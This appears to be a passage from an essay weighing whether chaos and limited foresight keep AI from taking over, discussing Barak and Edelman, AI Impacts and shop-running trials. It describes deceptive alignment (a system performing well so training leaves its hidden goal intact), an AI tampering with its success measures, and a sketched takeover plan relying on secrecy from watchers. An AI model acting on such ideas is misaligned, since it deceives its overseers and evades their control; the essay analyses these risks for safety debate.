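|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 55% | 63% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 65% | 85% | 99.9% | practically certain |

A player with a 55 percent chance of winning each contest is only slightly better than her opponent, but she is almost sure to be ahead after a thousand contests. The effect is stronger if winners can stake their winnings on later contests. A gambler who wins 55 percent of even-money bets and stakes a tenth of her current money each time will typically have about 150 times as much as she started with after 1,001 bets. An AI that trades shares, writes software and negotiates with suppliers all day could take part in many thousands of such contests.

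But real contests are often connected. Suppose the player relies on one theory about her opponents that is equally likely to be right or wrong. If it is right, she wins 65 percent of the contests, and if it is wrong, she wins 45 percent. Her average is still 55 percent, but her chance of winning most of 1,001 contests is about half, because a wrong theory hurts her in every contest. Opponents also learn. A trick that works on the first ten companies may fail on the eleventh because the first ten have warned it.

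Other contests end at the first defeat. If the player has to win ten in a row, a 55 percent chance in each gives her only a 1 in 400 chance overall. Similarly, if a secret plot has 50 steps and each has a 95 percent chance of escaping notice, the whole plot has less than an 8 percent chance of going unnoticed. A defender against repeated attacks needs far more than a slight edge if one successful attack would be catastrophic, because an attacker with a 1 percent chance of success each time will probably succeed at least once in a hundred attempts.

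### People with AI tools against AI alone

Barak and Edelman assume that a person with good short-term AI can keep up with an AI working alone. In a footnote, they cite a precedent from the 1990s and 2000s, when teams of a human and a chess program consistently beat chess programs playing alone. No major tournament of this kind seems to have taken place since AlphaZero appeared, and they presume this is because the human would contribute nothing.

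Chess may be a misleading precedent because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, while a company also has to choose its goals. Still, chess suggests that a partnership between a person and a machine can be the strongest arrangement temporarily. Requiring a person to approve every decision also limits the team's speed to how fast she can read.

The partnership also depends on the AI systems remaining tools. Barak and Edelman argue that a system trained on short tasks has little reason to develop distant goals. Their example is a language model trained to predict the next word. If its goal were to make its whole output as predictable as possible, it could write "blah" forever, because after ten or so repetitions the next "blah" is easy to predict. Language models of that time didn't do this, because their training rewarded them for predicting one word at a time in text written by people.

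In the LessWrong discussion of *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, a commenter described how businesses might unintentionally train an AI system to pursue longer-term goals. Suppose a company trains an AI to write code and judges it by short-term measures, such as whether users seem happy that day. A capable enough system may learn to tamper with those measures. The company would naturally respond by judging it on results over a month, then a year, and so on, which would train it to pursue increasingly distant outcomes.

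The Alignment Forum copy of the discussion includes a second possibility, deceptive alignment. A system that happens to acquire a long-term goal during training has a reason to perform well on every short task, because poor performance would lead the training process to change its goal. Its developers would then see the same good behaviour they would expect from a harmless tool. Neither mechanism requires anyone to want a long-range planner. Both describe what could happen, not how likely it is.

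Barak and Edelman also argued that long-range planners would be hard to train. If a system is rewarded only at the end of a long task, and each step may lead to a dead end, it rarely receives any useful signal. With a 10 percent chance of a dead end at each step, it would finish a 50-step task about once in 200 attempts. METR's measurements since then suggest that developers have found ways around this difficulty for software tasks that take people hours, but there is no comparable evidence yet for strategies that take years.

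### AI systems in charge of a shop

Early trials of AI systems running businesses went wrong because of ordinary mistakes rather than chaos. In February 2025 the company Andon Labs published Vending-Bench, a test in which an AI runs a simulated vending-machine business for several simulated months. Starting with $500, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried it finished with $844. But every model had some runs in which it misread a delivery date or forgot an order, and then rarely recovered.

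Later that spring, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. It lost money, selling metal cubes for less than they had cost and letting customers talk it into discounts. In a second phase, newer models with better tools mostly made a profit. Anthropic also appointed another AI as chief executive to keep the shopkeeper disciplined, but reported that this hadn't helped much.

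Better tools helped and an AI chief executive didn't, which is consistent with Barak and Edelman's argument. But the chief executive was no more capable than the shopkeeper it supervised, so the trial couldn't show what a much better strategist would achieve. A firmer system with a working spreadsheet would have avoided selling cubes at a loss, without needing better long-range foresight.

### Which dangers need long forecasts?

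Chaos does rule out some stories about superintelligence. In an example from AI Impacts, an AI locked in a box says something to its keeper, who then uses a slightly different tone of voice with the next person she meets. This sets off a chain of events that no human could follow, and it ends with tiny factories that kill everyone. AI Impacts calls the idea ridiculous, which seems right, because the AI would have to predict the exact behaviour of many people and things, one after another, with no chance to correct a mistake.

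In another story, the AI makes an exact copy of someone's brain, tries thousands of messages on the copy and sends the person the one that worked. AI Impacts points out that chaos among nerve cells typically has a Lyapunov time of less than a second, so where it affects behaviour, the copy would soon act differently from the original. But advertisers find messages that work without copying anyone's brain, by trying several on large groups and keeping the one that sells best. An AI that talks to millions of people could do the same much faster.

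Barak and Edelman say an AI's plan to take over the world might require setting up many companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building secret laboratories. It could take years but wouldn't need an exact forecast. If one company failed, the AI could start another. Keeping the plan secret would be harder than dealing with chaos, because once people discover the plan they may not allow a second attempt. The AI's chances would depend largely on how closely people were watching.

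Several other dangers require even less foresight. An AI that breaks into computer systems finds out within seconds whether an attack has worked, and can try another if it hasn't. People might also hand over more and more decisions because the AI makes each one slightly better or more cheaply, until they can no longer manage without it. No one has to plan that outcome. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would provide and how easily people could then create dangerous technologies. Someone who used it to design a weapon would need good engineering, which is where Barak and Edelman expect AI to be strongest.

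Barak's later case for optimism relies much less on limited foresight. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he expected AI to become superhuman in more and more respects within about two to four years. He argued that humanity could still survive a hostile superintelligence, because the harm it can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea might have ruled the world if it had had its present weapons two hundred years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state. Similarly, he thinks a hostile AI could be contained if friendly ones had more computing power. He wrote that "we'd be doomed" if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy humanity.

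He allows that intelligence may help attackers and defenders by different amounts, but he doubts that attackers would gain much more. He points out that in past surprise attacks, such as Pearl Harbor and 9/11, more intelligence would often have helped the defenders most. He also suggests that many attackers would have called off their plans if they had foreseen the results, since the attacks usually didn't serve their aims. That may be true of attackers who value something their victims could destroy in retaliation. The argument is less reassuring when the attacker is an AI with nothing to lose, or when an attack has to succeed only once.

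His argument also requires the defenders' AI systems to do what people want. He wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) that models were becoming better aligned as they became more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.
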